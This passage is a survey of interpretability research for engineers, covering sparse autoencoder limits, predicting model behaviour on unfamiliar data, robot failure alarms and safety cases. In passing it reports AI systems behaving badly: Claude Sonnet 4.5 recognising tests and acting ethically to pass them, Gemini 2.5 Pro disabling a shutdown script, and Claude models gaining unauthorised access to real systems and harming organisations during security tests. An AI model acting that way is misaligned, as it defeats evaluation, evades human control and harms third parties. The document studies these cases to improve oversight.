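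Zhong and colleagues therefore also examined the tools' scores without the agent. The gradient scores tended to be higher for the facts that determined the decision. The other tools' scores mostly reflected which facts were in the prompt and their values. A feature for "red car" may be very strong because the car is red, even if colour has no effect on the decision. This is a good reason to rank features by their effect on the output instead of their strength. However, the SAE method in this test already used gradients to choose its features, and it still didn't help reliably. An automated search through 78 further experiments found only modest improvements over gradient attribution.

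The rules in this study were simple, and Zhong and colleagues argue that methods that struggle with them are unlikely to solve harder audits. However, both benchmarks used implanted behaviours. *AuditBench* notes that such narrow training changes a small, interpretable part of a model, which may make the behaviour easier to find than a natural fault. Karvonen and colleagues say it is unclear whether the benefits measured in such games carry over to natural behaviour, and they found that SAEs gave no advantage in their own test on behaviour that nobody had implanted.

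### When a feature is a poor explanation

The causal experiments used to support SAE explanations also have problems. Lee and colleagues argue that interpretation can count as evaluation if it finds the causes of known faults, detects faulty reasoning behind correct answers, or predicts faults before they appear. To do this, its claims must be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They think many current claims about features don't meet this standard.

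A feature may affect several behaviours at once, which makes the cause of a failure hard to isolate. If ablating a "familiar name" feature stops an invented citation but also makes the model worse at recalling true ones, the experiment has not isolated the cause of the invention. A feature's effects can also vary between inputs. Lee and colleagues describe a refusal feature, found in chat conversations, that failed to generalise to ordinary web text in the same model.

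Different explanations can also fit the same results. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model trained on data in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that makes the model choose the masculine form in Spanish could then represent "doctor" or "male". If it represents "doctor", the model is inferring gender from a person's job, but if it represents "male", the model may just be expressing a gender stated in the sentence. Ablating the neuron on sentences like the training data has the same effect in either case. To tell them apart, the investigator needs sentences that only one label fits, such as one about a male nurse.

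Even a real feature may have a misleading label. SAEs have too many features for people to inspect, so researchers usually use one language model to write the labels and another to grade them. Kim and colleagues object that this leaves little human oversight, and that different models often give contradictory labels for the same feature. They give the example of a feature that responds to "freind", "adress" and "recieve". A label based on what these words mean would miss that they are all misspelled. Other features respond to mixed examples with no common pattern, so no label could be right.

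Some faults come from the sparse autoencoder rather than its labels. It may split one concept arbitrarily between two features so that, for example, each responds to a different set of mathematical words. Each feature looks sensible on its own, but an investigator who ablates only one may see little effect and wrongly conclude that the concept doesn't matter.

Kim and colleagues try to sort these faults with a tool that compares labels from three language models and shows a person the features most worth checking. The person's decisions on a small sample train a classifier to sort the rest. Agreement between the models is imperfect evidence because they may share biases. Anthropic's Jacobian lens avoids labels. It estimates how activations in the middle of a model influence later ones, and expresses the concepts the middle activations represent as words. In October 2026, Anthropic described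 an improved version that was better at recovering the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning.

The best defence of the Haiku explanation is that changing the features changed the answers, so the explanation does not depend entirely on labels. Lindsey and colleagues regard such changes in the output as their most important evidence. Some of their other checks were weaker because they held activations in the earlier layers at fixed values during each experiment, which forced the direct effects on features in those layers to agree with the graph. In Anthropic's informal *Circuits Updates* of May 2026, Goel, Kauvar and Turner report that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether steering it will change behaviour. This could help investigators choose which features to test, but it does not rule out rival explanations.

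### How two laboratories changed course

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and later gave them lower priority. Nanda, Smith and colleagues say they had measured progress by how accurately and sparsely SAEs reconstruct activations, without knowing how accurate the reconstruction had to be for any practical purpose. SAEs did poorly on several practical tests, including a test of whether probes built on them work better on unfamiliar data. The team still considers SAEs powerful for discovering things nobody thought to look for, but once investigators clearly suspect something specific, it recommends collecting examples of it and studying it directly.

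The team's main example of useful interpretability comes from Anthropic. In tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025, the measured rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, but the model was often recognising the tests and choosing the most ethical action to pass. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted from the model's activations a direction associated with recognising tests, the rate rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple steering. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said that the method that worked was subtracting the difference in activations on a single pair of prompts.

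Researchers can explain some failures without examining a model's internals. The DeepMind team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down before it had finished a set of mathematics problems. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused by two instructions it could not both follow, although its behaviour looked like resistance to human control. The researchers tested this explanation by changing one sentence in the prompt so that it gave shutdown absolute priority, and the model then always complied.

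*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum post, objects that judging interpretability against such simple methods favours work that improves a score over work that produces understanding. This is a reasonable concern about basic research, which may take years to become useful. But an engineer with a faulty model has to choose a tool now, and the comparison shows which one is worth the effort.

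Anthropic has also moved towards practical work. Lindsey, the first author of the Haiku study, wrote in December 2026 that its interpretability team was concentrating on two safety applications: monitoring for misalignment that models do not put into words, and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. Lindsey gives recent security incidents as a reason for the work on root causes.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The test instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. Anthropic found three cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and the fourth in transcripts that this search had missed. It then scanned roughly 481 million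 transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged, and found no further cases of similar severity.

The search used only text, which is enough to notice a connection to a real web address. Explaining the behaviour is harder, because a model that believed it was in a simulation has a different fault from one that recognised a real system and carried on. Lindsey writes that such investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted, which its written reasoning may not fully reveal. Researchers can use the model's activations to test whether it represented the system as real, and whether changing that representation changes the action.

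The simulation explanation cannot account for every incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers tests in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model acted outside the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributes the incidents to poor operational security and to two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. These faults describe the behaviour much more generally than the Haiku explanation does, and to prevent the behaviour, a developer also needs to know what in training produced it.

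Developers often train one model on another's answers, and the new model can inherit unwanted traits as well as abilities, even after the developers remove every answer that obviously shows those traits. In *GhostBusters* (2026), Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda developed a method that identified an implanted trait by comparing a dataset from the model that had it with one from a clean model. They didn't need to know in advance what the trait was. However, the comparison needs a clean dataset, which the developers of a model with a natural fault may not have.

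## Predicting behaviour in unfamiliar conditions from a model's internals

Engineers who want assurance that a model will work in a new hospital or on an unfamiliar road have to anticipate failures that nobody has seen, unlike researchers who trace an invented citation to its cause after it has appeared. Test scores help little with this, because several rules can fit the same data perfectly and still give different answers in new conditions.

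Take a model that learns to label strings of brackets as true or false. In its training data, every true string is properly nested, and every false string has unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Let o(j) and c(j) be the numbers of opening and closing brackets up to position j in a string of length n. The model could then have learned either of these rules:

- Equal count: the string is true if o(n) = c(n).
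- Nesting: the string is true if o(n) = c(n) and o(j) ≥ c(j) at every position, so that no bracket closes before it opens.

| String | Equal count | Nesting | In the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | True | True | Yes, labelled true |
| (())) | False | False | Yes, labelled false |
|)( | True | False | No |

Both rules give the right answer for every string like the first two, so testing on such strings cannot show which rule the model learned. Anyone who thinks of both rules can find out by testing a few strings like the third. But for most real tasks nobody can list the possible rules, and the unfamiliar data may not exist yet. Engineers then have only the familiar data and the model's internals, which may differ depending on the rule the model learned, even when both rules give the same answers.

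### Predicting a model's rule from its attention

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), Li, Kaufmann and colleagues looked for such traces in 270 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They trained every model on the bracket task but varied the number of layers, other training settings, the random starting values and the order of the data. Each model was at least 99% accurate on familiar strings.

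The researchers then showed the models 1,000 strings on which the two rules disagree. About a quarter of the models (66) called every string true, as the equal-count rule requires. Another 28 called at least 90% of them false, as nesting requires, and the rest fell in between. Changing only the starting values or the order of the data sometimes moved the percentage of strings called false by more than 90 points.

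Eighteen models unexpectedly judged the unfamiliar strings by their first bracket alone. This shortcut gets half of the false training strings wrong, so the models could not have been relying on it for familiar strings. Li and colleagues suspect that the models picked it up early in training and later learned to suppress it only on strings like those they were trained on.

Li and colleagues examined each model's attention heads to predict which rule it would follow. At each position in a text, an attention head gives every earlier position a weight, which determines how much information it takes from there. These models give their answer at the end of the string, so the researchers looked at the weights each head assigned from that position. They called a position a violation if more brackets had closed than opened by that point. A head counted as hierarchical if its weights cleanly separated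 violations from other positions in at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both. They predicted that models with such a head would follow the nesting rule.

Among the 180 models with two or three layers, the prediction was right for 96% of those with a hierarchical head. About a third of the models that favoured nesting had no such head, so the prediction missed them.

Li and colleagues also compared this method with two others, including one that used only the training settings, such as the number of layers. The table gives the AUC for picking out the models that follow the nesting rule, among models not used to fit the predictor:

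| Basis of the prediction | Settings seen before | New settings |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General statistics about attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

Developers who have already trained many models with the same settings would do better to check how those models behaved. Attention was more useful for untried settings, although an AUC of 0.73 still means many wrong predictions.

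The researchers repeated the study with 79 larger models that turn English statements into questions. Given "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", a model that has learned to move the main verb's auxiliary produces "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", while one that has learned to move the first auxiliary produces "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" The training sentences fitted both rules. Of the models with an attention head that focused on the main verb's auxiliary, 76% favoured the correct rule on new sentences. But the paper's figures imply that about 67% of all 79 models favoured it, so knowing that a model had such a head only slightly improved the prediction.

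### When the pattern works against the rule

In the bracket results, hierarchical heads were a sign of the nesting rule, but some of them interfered with it. Li and colleagues tested whether these heads carry out the rule by making every head give equal weight to all positions. Models with heads that always favoured violations then followed the rule less often, as expected if those heads help carry it out. But models with another type of hierarchical head, which switches between violations and other positions depending on how the string ends, followed the rule more often.

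This reversal appeared when the researchers classified heads by their behaviour on unfamiliar strings. When they instead used behaviour on familiar strings, which is all an engineer would have, ablating either type tended to weaken the nesting rule. The results differ partly because a quarter of the switching heads behaved differently on the unfamiliar strings and consistently favoured violations.

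Ablation on familiar data can also mislead. Equalising the attention weights lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and the effects on familiar and unfamiliar strings were weakly correlated (0.24). If an engineer switches off a head and sees no change on the test set, that head could easily still matter in new conditions.

### Checking whether a known mechanism is at work

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried to predict whether a single model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, would answer a particular new prompt correctly. They identified how the model solves a task on familiar prompts, then checked whether it used the same mechanism on the new one.

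In one of their tasks, the model must say whether an item's price lies between two limits. A sensible procedure is to check whether the price is above the lower limit and whether it is below the upper one, and answer yes if both are true. To find where the model represents one of these intermediate results, the researchers ran it on two prompts and copied part of the activations from one run into the other. If that part represents whether the price is above the lower limit, copying it should change the model's answer exactly as changing that result in the procedure would. A program searched for the directions in the activations for which copying most reliably had the predicted effect.

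The researchers then used these directions in a method called counterfactual simulation:

1. Run the model on the new prompt and record the activations along the chosen directions.
2. Run it on a familiar prompt, but insert the recorded values.
3. Check whether the model gives the answer that the procedure implies for the inserted result.
4. Repeat this with k familiar prompts and calculate the share of successes.

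If the inserted values produce the implied answer in 18 of 20 familiar prompts, the score is 0.9. If the new prompt stopped the model from making the comparison properly, the inserted values will not reliably control the answer, and the score will be low.

Another method, value probing, takes less compute. It trains a linear probe on familiar prompts to read the intermediate result from the same directions. On a new prompt, the score is the probability the probe gives to the most likely value. A low score suggests that the activations lie between the values the model normally uses, or outside their usual range.

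Huang and colleagues tested these methods on the price task and four others: picking out the right name in a sentence (like the one about Mary and John), recalling facts, answering multiple-choice questions and following an instruction. For each task, they changed the prompts in two ways that kept the correct answer the same. They compared the methods with the model's confidence (the probability it assigned to its own output) and with an ordinary probe trained to predict correctness from the activations at the end of the prompt. The table gives the AUC for telling correct answers from wrong ones under one change per task, using the best reported versions of confidence and counterfactual simulation.

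| Task | Change to the prompts | Model's accuracy | Confidence | Ordinary probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices | Different currency format | 96% → 91% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Names | Names from another language | 98% → 83% | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Facts | Different worked examples | 90% → 78% | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Multiple choice | Added distraction | 65% → 55% | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
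| Instruction | Rephrased prompt | 97% → 92% | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten conditions. The ordinary probe had a higher AUC on familiar price questions (0.96, compared with 0.91 for counterfactual simulation), but when the currency changed, the probe lost most of its advantage over guessing.

The gains were largest for names and prices, where researchers understand the mechanism well. The multiple-choice questions cover subjects from law to algebra and share little but their format, so there was less of a mechanism to check. On familiar multiple-choice questions, confidence did slightly better than counterfactual simulation (0.81 against 0.79). Confidence also reached 0.93 on the instruction task when the researchers made the prompts longer.

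The directions also have to come from the right stage of the computation. Huang and colleagues found directions in early layers that controlled the model's answer very reliably but predicted errors poorly. They suggest that the model computes these early results easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly.

Huang and colleagues conclude that only features the model actually uses can reliably indicate how it will behave. They were judging single answers from one model, for which it matters whether the model is using its usual mechanism. This matters less in the bracket study, where Li and colleagues compared many models. Their results seem to conflict with Huang's conclusion because some heads predicted a rule that they worked against. But a by-product of learning a rule can help identify the models that learned it, much as a symptom can indicate a disease without causing it.

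### What a certified circuit guarantees

Methods that depend on a known mechanism are unreliable if the mechanism changes with the examples used to find it, as circuits often do. For example, researchers looking for the circuit a network uses to recognise crocodiles may find a different one if they replace a few of their photographs.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, address this by repeating the search on 1,000 random subsets of the examples, leaving out each example with probability p. They keep a part of the network only if the search selects it in almost every subset, meaning with a probability above a threshold τ. Parts that the search selects only some of the time stay out of the circuit. With 99.9% confidence, the decisions to keep or reject a part would then stay the same after any r changes to the set of examples, where

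r = ⌊ln(1.5 − τ) / ln p⌋

A change means adding, removing or replacing one example, and the brackets mean rounding down. For their main results on images, the researchers used τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, which gives ln 0.55 / ln 0.6 ≈ 1.17, so r = 1. They used 50 photographs per class, and the certificate covers a change to one of them, but not what the network does with a new photograph.

The evidence about new photographs comes from a separate experiment. The researchers switched off everything outside the circuit for a class and measured how often the rest of the network recognised that class:

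| Test images | Whole network | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar (ImageNet) | 78% | 83% | 95% |
| Blurred | 57% | 72% | 92% |
| Unusual settings and poses | 20% | 73% | 93% |
| Selected because they fool classifiers | 7% | 60% | 94% |

These figures don't establish robustness, because the researchers tested each circuit only on images of its own class. A crocodile circuit that answered "crocodile" to every image would score 100%, and the paper reports no test on other animals. It also reports 98% accuracy on objects that belong to none of the network's 1,000 classes, and it is unclear what a correct answer would be for those objects.

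The circuit's score is also a poor guide to the performance of the whole network, which is what engineers would deploy. On the hardest images, the certified circuit was right 94% of the time and the whole network 7%, so predictions of the network's behaviour based on the circuit would have been badly wrong.

The tests on GPT-2 are more informative because the right answer varies from prompt to prompt, so a circuit cannot score well by always giving the same one. On a name task with distracting clauses added, the whole model got 79% right, an ordinary circuit 85% and a certified circuit 91%. The researchers chose the size of each circuit that scored best on these same prompts, which probably inflates the scores of both kinds of circuit. Certification still makes a circuit better evidence about what the network computes, because the result no longer depends on one or two examples. For instance,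 certification left out parts of a circuit for digital watches that mostly responded to hands and wrists.

### Warning signs before a robot fails

A few seconds' warning may be enough to prevent a robot accident. Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, studied OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot arm using camera images and a written instruction. They ran it 500 times in a simulator on ten household tasks, such as putting two moka pots on a stove, and it succeeded in 51.6% of runs. They trained a logistic regression to predict failure from either the model's activations, averaged over the last 40 steps, or the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). On 95 runs kept for testing, the AUC was about 0.8 with either input.

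A warning is useful only if the robot can still recover. The researchers therefore restored saved moments from failed runs, let the model continue four times from each one, and estimated the point after which it almost never succeeded. Before this point, the AUC was 0.71 with SAE features and 0.65 with raw activations, and the margins of error overlapped. The usefulness of the alarm with SAE features depended on how high the predicted probability of failure had to be to set it off:

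| Probability that triggers the alarm | Successful runs with a false alarm | Failures caught in time | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 88% | 190 steps |
| 0.7 | 25% | 55% | 160 steps |
| 0.9 | 14% | 33% | 70 steps |

If a better robot failed in 50 of 1,000 runs and the alarm worked equally well on it, the strictest setting would catch about 17 failures in time and interrupt about 133 runs that would have succeeded.

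Part of the signal may come from which task the robot is doing. OpenVLA succeeded in 80% of its attempts to put a book in a desk caddy but only 12% of those with the two moka pots. Ranking all 500 runs by their task's failure rate, without looking at the model, gives an AUC of about 0.70. Rogers and colleagues do not report this comparison. They also tested the alarm on the same ten tasks they trained it on, so their results do not show how it would work in unfamiliar conditions.

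In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) blocked part of the camera's view, and the robot's success rate fell from 57% to 17%. Within the failed runs, a probe on the activations picked out the steps shortly before failure with an AUC of 0.97. Without retraining, the same probe scored 0.69 on failures caused by a shaking camera. It also gave an average of 3.3 warnings per run when the view was normal. The 0.97 is probably an overestimate, because the researchers trained and tested the probe on the same tasks and starting positions.

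### Features that did not carry over

SAEs might help with unfamiliar data because each feature is supposed to stand for a concept, and a concept should stay the same when the wording changes. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on Gemma 2 in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They compared probes trained on SAE features with ordinary logistic regression on the raw activations, using eight datasets in which the test examples differed from the training examples. Some test examples were translations, some replaced historical figures with cartoon characters, and some were harder versions of grammar and logic tests. Logistic regression generally did better.

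In one failure, the best feature for detecting the phrase "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 after translation into French. The researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages and found that the feature was most active for English and inactive for French, which explains the drop. The label "mentions of living rooms" had seemed right because everyone had checked it only on English text.

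Kantamneni and colleagues also tested whether the probes had picked up irrelevant features, by having a language model rank each probe's features by relevance and then removing the least relevant. On two of the datasets, this raised the AUC by 0.02 and 0.05, much less than the probes had lost on the unfamiliar data. Most of the loss seemed to occur because relevant features stopped working on that data.

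Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, studied a more abstract concept, whether a question can be answered from the information given. They looked for SAE features that separated answerable from unanswerable questions about short passages, then tested those features on other kinds of question. One kind asked for n × t when the prompt gave values for n and u but not t. Another asked for the age of a person who might or might not be famous.

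On the original questions, the best features were about 80% accurate and a linear probe on the raw activations was about 90% accurate. On the other kinds of question, accuracy varied widely for both. In one layer, both did well on equations, but the features did poorly on yes-or-no questions and the probe did poorly on questions about celebrities. Combining several features improved accuracy on the original questions but not on the new ones.

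The researchers also found that an earlier layer contained good features for the yes-or-no questions, equations and celebrities. The search had missed them because other features worked better on the original passages. An engineer could find them using examples of the new questions, but those questions would then no longer be unfamiliar.

### Why new combinations are hard

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why probes and SAEs fail when familiar concepts appear in new combinations. Networks seem to represent more concepts than a layer has activations, so the directions for different concepts must overlap. A probe can learn to correct for the overlaps in its training data, but new combinations of concepts produce different overlaps.

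Suppose a layer has two activations and represents three concepts, each either present or absent, with the directions A = (1, 0), B = (0.8, 0.6) and C = (0, 1). In the training data, A and C each appear only when B is present. The probe is meant to detect A.

| Concepts present | Activations | First minus second | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | (1.8, 0.6) | 1.2 | A is present |
| B and C | (0.8, 1.6) | −0.8 | A is absent |
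| A and C (new) | (1, 1) | 0 | A is absent |

The probe subtracts the second activation from the first and puts its threshold halfway between the two training values, at 0.2. It gets every training example right but fails on the new combination. The activations still contain the answer, because only A and C together give (1, 1), but this probe cannot extract it.

Overlap between concepts does less damage when a network has more activations. Barin-Pacela and colleagues calculate that if a network has a million concepts and 100 are present at once, a suitable nonlinear method can recover them from about 920 activations, but a linear probe needs about 20,000. A typical language model has around 4,000, which would be enough for the nonlinear method but not for the linear probe.

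SAEs are nonlinear, so they could in principle do better than linear probes. To find out why they don't, the researchers created artificial data for which they knew the true concept directions. They compared SAEs with sparse coding, an older method that searches for the best set of feature strengths for each input separately:

minimise ½‖a − Wh‖² + λ · Σ |hᵢ|

Here, a is the list of activations, W is the dictionary of directions, and h is the list of strengths. An SAE instead calculates the strengths with a fixed formula learned from its training data.

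With the true dictionary, sparse coding was about 97% accurate on new combinations, even with 10,000 concepts. With a dictionary learned by an SAE, it did little better than the SAE itself, because many of the learned directions were wrong. The main problem was therefore the dictionary. An older way of learning dictionaries worked for up to 500 concepts, where it was 92% accurate on new combinations, compared with 83% for a linear probe, but it failed with more.

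This could explain the results on language models, but nobody has shown that it does. In their tests on Gemma 2, Barin-Pacela and colleagues had to use familiar kinds of text because no public benchmark holds back known combinations of concepts. Sparse coding scored 95.8% on that text, only slightly above a linear probe (95.6%) and an SAE (94.6%).

### What the successful predictions relied on

The failed methods mostly chose features by how well they matched the labels on familiar data. As with the two bracket rules, many features can match those labels equally well but behave differently on unfamiliar data. For example, a feature for the English words "living room" and a feature for the idea of a living room look the same until someone tests them in another language. Huang and colleagues found the same problem in Llama. Activations in many places predicted correctness on familiar prompts,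 but few still did after the prompts changed, and those few were mostly in places that affected the model's answers.

The more successful studies used information that labels from familiar conditions could not provide. Huang and colleagues knew the correct procedure for a task and tested whether the model followed it. Li and colleagues knew which rules to look for and could check their predictions on hundreds of models. An engineer with one large model and a loosely defined task may have neither kind of information.

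Knowing the mechanism also helps only if that mechanism would still give the right answer in the new conditions. Huang and colleagues changed the currency or the wording, but never the procedure for getting the right answer. In the pneumonia model, the asthma rule would have run unchanged even after it stopped being right, so checking that it was still running would not have revealed the error.

The results from Kantamneni and colleagues count against SAE features but not against using internals in general, because the logistic regression that outperformed those features also used the model's activations. Logistic regression may be the better choice for an engineer who has labelled examples and only needs to detect a concept.

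### The cheaper alternative

Ordinary out-of-distribution detection does not require anyone to understand the model. A detector flags inputs that look unlike the training data, for example because the model's confidence is low or its activations are far from those of any training example. The system can then hand the case to a person.

Unfamiliar inputs are often harmless, which limits this approach. After the currency format changed, Llama still answered 91% of the price questions correctly. A perfect detector of unfamiliar prompts would flag all of these questions, about ten answered correctly for every one answered wrongly, and could not tell the two groups apart. Counterfactual simulation distinguished them with an AUC of 0.86. A detector can also miss an input that looks ordinary but contains a combination that the model handles badly.

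The model already calculates confidence, so using it takes almost no extra work, and it applies to any task. Counterfactual simulation with 20 familiar prompts takes about 20 times as much computing, plus the work of finding the mechanism. For multiple-choice questions with an added distraction, it raised the AUC only from 0.77 to 0.81, which many engineers would not consider worth the effort, but for prices in a new currency it raised the AUC from 0.63 to 0.86.

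Huang and colleagues compared their methods with confidence and ordinary probes, but not with detectors designed specifically to recognise unfamiliar inputs, so it is unclear how much of the advantage would remain against a stronger baseline. The two approaches could also be combined, using a detector that needs little computation to screen every input and running the more computationally demanding check only on those it flags.

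## What interpretability can contribute to a safety argument

An engineer who can predict some of a model's errors still has to convince other people that the system is safe enough for its stated use. In aerospace, rail and nuclear power, engineers do this with a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. They start with a broad claim, such as "this device will not expose patients to unacceptable risk", and divide it into narrower claims until a test result or a calculation can support each one. A reviewer can then look for claims with weak evidence and for dangers that no claim covers.

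Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) adapted this practice to learned models in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, which comes from the same York programme as Ward's list of benefits. AMLAS takes developers through six stages and gives them template arguments to complete with their own evidence. Mohseni, Yu and colleagues (2021) explain in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* that the stages on scope and requirements connect the hazards of the whole system to what the model has to achieve.

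McDermid and colleagues trained networks to predict when patients can come off a ventilator. If such a model wrongly calls a patient ready, doctors may withdraw the ventilator too early. If it misses a patient who is ready, that patient stays on the ventilator longer than necessary. The table uses this model as an example and follows it through the six stages. The last column lists where interpretability could help, although AMLAS does not require it there.

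| AMLAS stage | Question about the ventilator model | Where interpretability could enter |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance scoping | How could a wrong prediction harm a patient? | Nowhere yet, since there is no model |
| Safety requirements | How often may the model wrongly call a patient ready? | Only through experience with earlier models |
| Data management | Do the records cover the patients the hospital treats? | Reading a simple model may expose gaps or recording errors |
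| Model learning | Why did the developers choose this type of model? | A transparent model lets doctors inspect the rule |
| Model verification | Does the model meet the requirements on new patients? | Explanations may suggest why it fails, and some models allow a guaranteed limit |
| Model deployment | Does it stay safe in daily use? | Doctors can question a prediction, and investigators can examine an accident |

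Ward likewise expects developers to need explanations from the data management stage onwards. At that stage, a readable model can expose gaps such as the heart rates recorded as zero in the pneumonia database.

At the verification stage, engineers could use McDermid and colleagues' feature attributions to decide what to test. One network gave more weight to age and gender than the other, so engineers might test whether it treats men and women differently. They could change the recorded gender in a few thousand records and count how many predictions change, and they could compare error rates for men and women. Neither test requires an explanation of the network's predictions. If the developers instead cited a low attribution score as evidence that the network ignores gender, they would also have to claim that the attribution method is faithful to this network and support that claim with evidence.

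### A limit that holds for every input

With some transparent models, engineers can calculate how far a prediction could ever stray from one they already trust. Wei, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning*, call this the maximum deviation:

max D(f(x), f₀(x)), over all x in C

Here f is the new model and f₀ is a reference model that people regard as safe. D measures the difference between their outputs, and C, the certification set, contains every input the model might receive.

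The reference might be a scoring system that doctors have used for decades, a simple model that experts have checked, or an earlier version of the model with a long record of use. The certification set should include improbable cases, such as a patient with a body temperature of 27°C, and can extend beyond the training data. For example, if developers trained a model only on men, they can include women in the set to find the model's largest departure from the reference for women.

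A maximum deviation is useful in a safety case because it limits the new model's error. If y is the correct answer, then for every input in the set

|f(x) − y| ≤ |f(x) − f₀(x)| + |f₀(x) − y|

Suppose a trusted formula for a drug dose is never wrong by more than 5 mg, and a new model never differs from the formula by more than 2 mg. Then the model is never wrong by more than 7 mg. This limit still holds when the mix of patients changes, as long as the formula stays within 5 mg of the correct dose in the new conditions. The same change could easily make an average test score misleading.

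Decision trees make the calculation simple. A tree sorts inputs into groups, called leaves, and gives every input in a leaf the same prediction. If one tree has 20 leaves and the other has 15, a program needs to compare at most 300 pairs of leaves. It skips any pair whose leaves can't share an input, then takes the largest difference in predictions among the rest.

For additive models, the program can look at each input variable separately. Suppose the new model and the reference are both additive and use two inputs, breathing rate and blood oxygen, which vary independently. For each input, the program subtracts the reference's curve from the new model's curve and finds the lowest and highest difference:

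| | Breathing rate | Blood oxygen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest difference | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| Highest difference | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

The new model's total can be at most 0.9 below the reference and at most 0.8 above it, so the largest absolute deviation is 0.9. Adding each input's largest absolute difference (0.5 and 0.7) would give 1.2, which is too high because those differences have opposite signs and partly cancel.

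If the totals are log-odds, a deviation's effect on a patient's predicted risk depends on the risk the reference gives. If the reference gives 50%, a deviation of −0.9 lowers the prediction to about 29%. If it gives 10%, the new model's prediction could range from about 4% to 20%. The upward deviation is then larger in percentage points, although smaller in log-odds. Engineers therefore have to choose D to match the harm they are worried about.

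With ten inputs that each take ten values, this method examines 100 values instead of ten billion combinations. If some combinations are impossible, the true maximum may be smaller than the calculated one, but never larger. In a GA2M like the pneumonia model, two pairwise interaction terms may share a variable and reach their extremes at different values of it. Adding up the extremes of every term then gives a valid limit, but it may be too loose to be useful.

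Wei and colleagues treat a large deviation from the reference as a reason to investigate, not as proof of danger, because the new model may have found a useful pattern that the reference missed. The program also returns the inputs that produce the deviation, which gives experts specific cases to examine.

A small deviation can also be falsely reassuring. In the pneumonia project, the logistic regression associated asthma with lower risk, just as the more complex models did. If engineers had used the unedited logistic regression as their reference, a new model with the same fault could have matched it closely. The calculation compares the models with each other and not with patient outcomes, so it cannot reveal an error they share.

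Some models allow such limits even though few people would call them interpretable. Wei and colleagues also studied one such type, tree ensembles, which combine the predictions of many trees. A program can calculate lower and upper limits on an ensemble's maximum deviation, and both remain valid even if it stops early. The upper limits were tight enough to be informative, and the maximum deviation did not grow as the researchers added trees. These calculations are possible because each tree has a simple structure, whether or not a person could follow the whole model.

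Neural networks are much harder to analyse. Wei and colleagues could offer only a general search, which tries inputs and looks for large differences. Unless something else is known about how quickly the network's output can change, this search gives only a lower limit on the largest difference, because it may miss a worse input. Mohseni and colleagues note that formally verifying a neural network is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every case. They add that small linear models for simple sensor data are much easier to verify than networks that process images.

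### Repairing a model by its explanation

Varshney and Alemzadeh argue that engineers cannot make a network's design inherently safe by explaining the network with a simpler model, checking that model, and repairing the network based on what they find. The simpler model is not the rule the network uses to make predictions, so deleting a bad rule from it leaves the network unchanged.

The reasoning behind maximum deviation shows where the problem lies. If e is the simpler model used as an explanation, then

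|f(x) − f₀(x)| ≤ |f(x) − e(x)| + |e(x) − f₀(x)|

Engineers can calculate the largest value of the last term because e is simple. But they also need the largest difference between the network and its explanation over the whole certification set, which is as hard to find as the answer they originally wanted. Developers usually measure this difference on a sample of ordinary cases. An explanation that matches the network on 999 cases in 1,000 could be completely wrong on the remaining one, and rare inputs are often what safety engineers worry about most. Wei and colleagues similarly warn that an unusual case may look harmless according to the explanation while the model's actual prediction for it does serious damage.

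Suppose the explanation of a ventilator network suggests that it relies on gender. The developers remove gender from the data and retrain. The new network may still infer gender from body weight or other measurements, and the old explanation doesn't apply to it. A new explanation would have the same limitation.

This objection rules out only one kind of safety claim, so repair can still have benefits. Inherently safe design is one of four strategies that Varshney borrowed from engineering, and a safety case can also rely on margins, safe failure and audits. If developers use an explanation to find a fault and then show on new patients that the repair worked, the evidence comes from those patients and holds even if the explanation was wrong. In the search for spurious signals in ImageNet, researchers likewise confirmed each suspicion on photographs that contained a bird feeder but no hummingbird.

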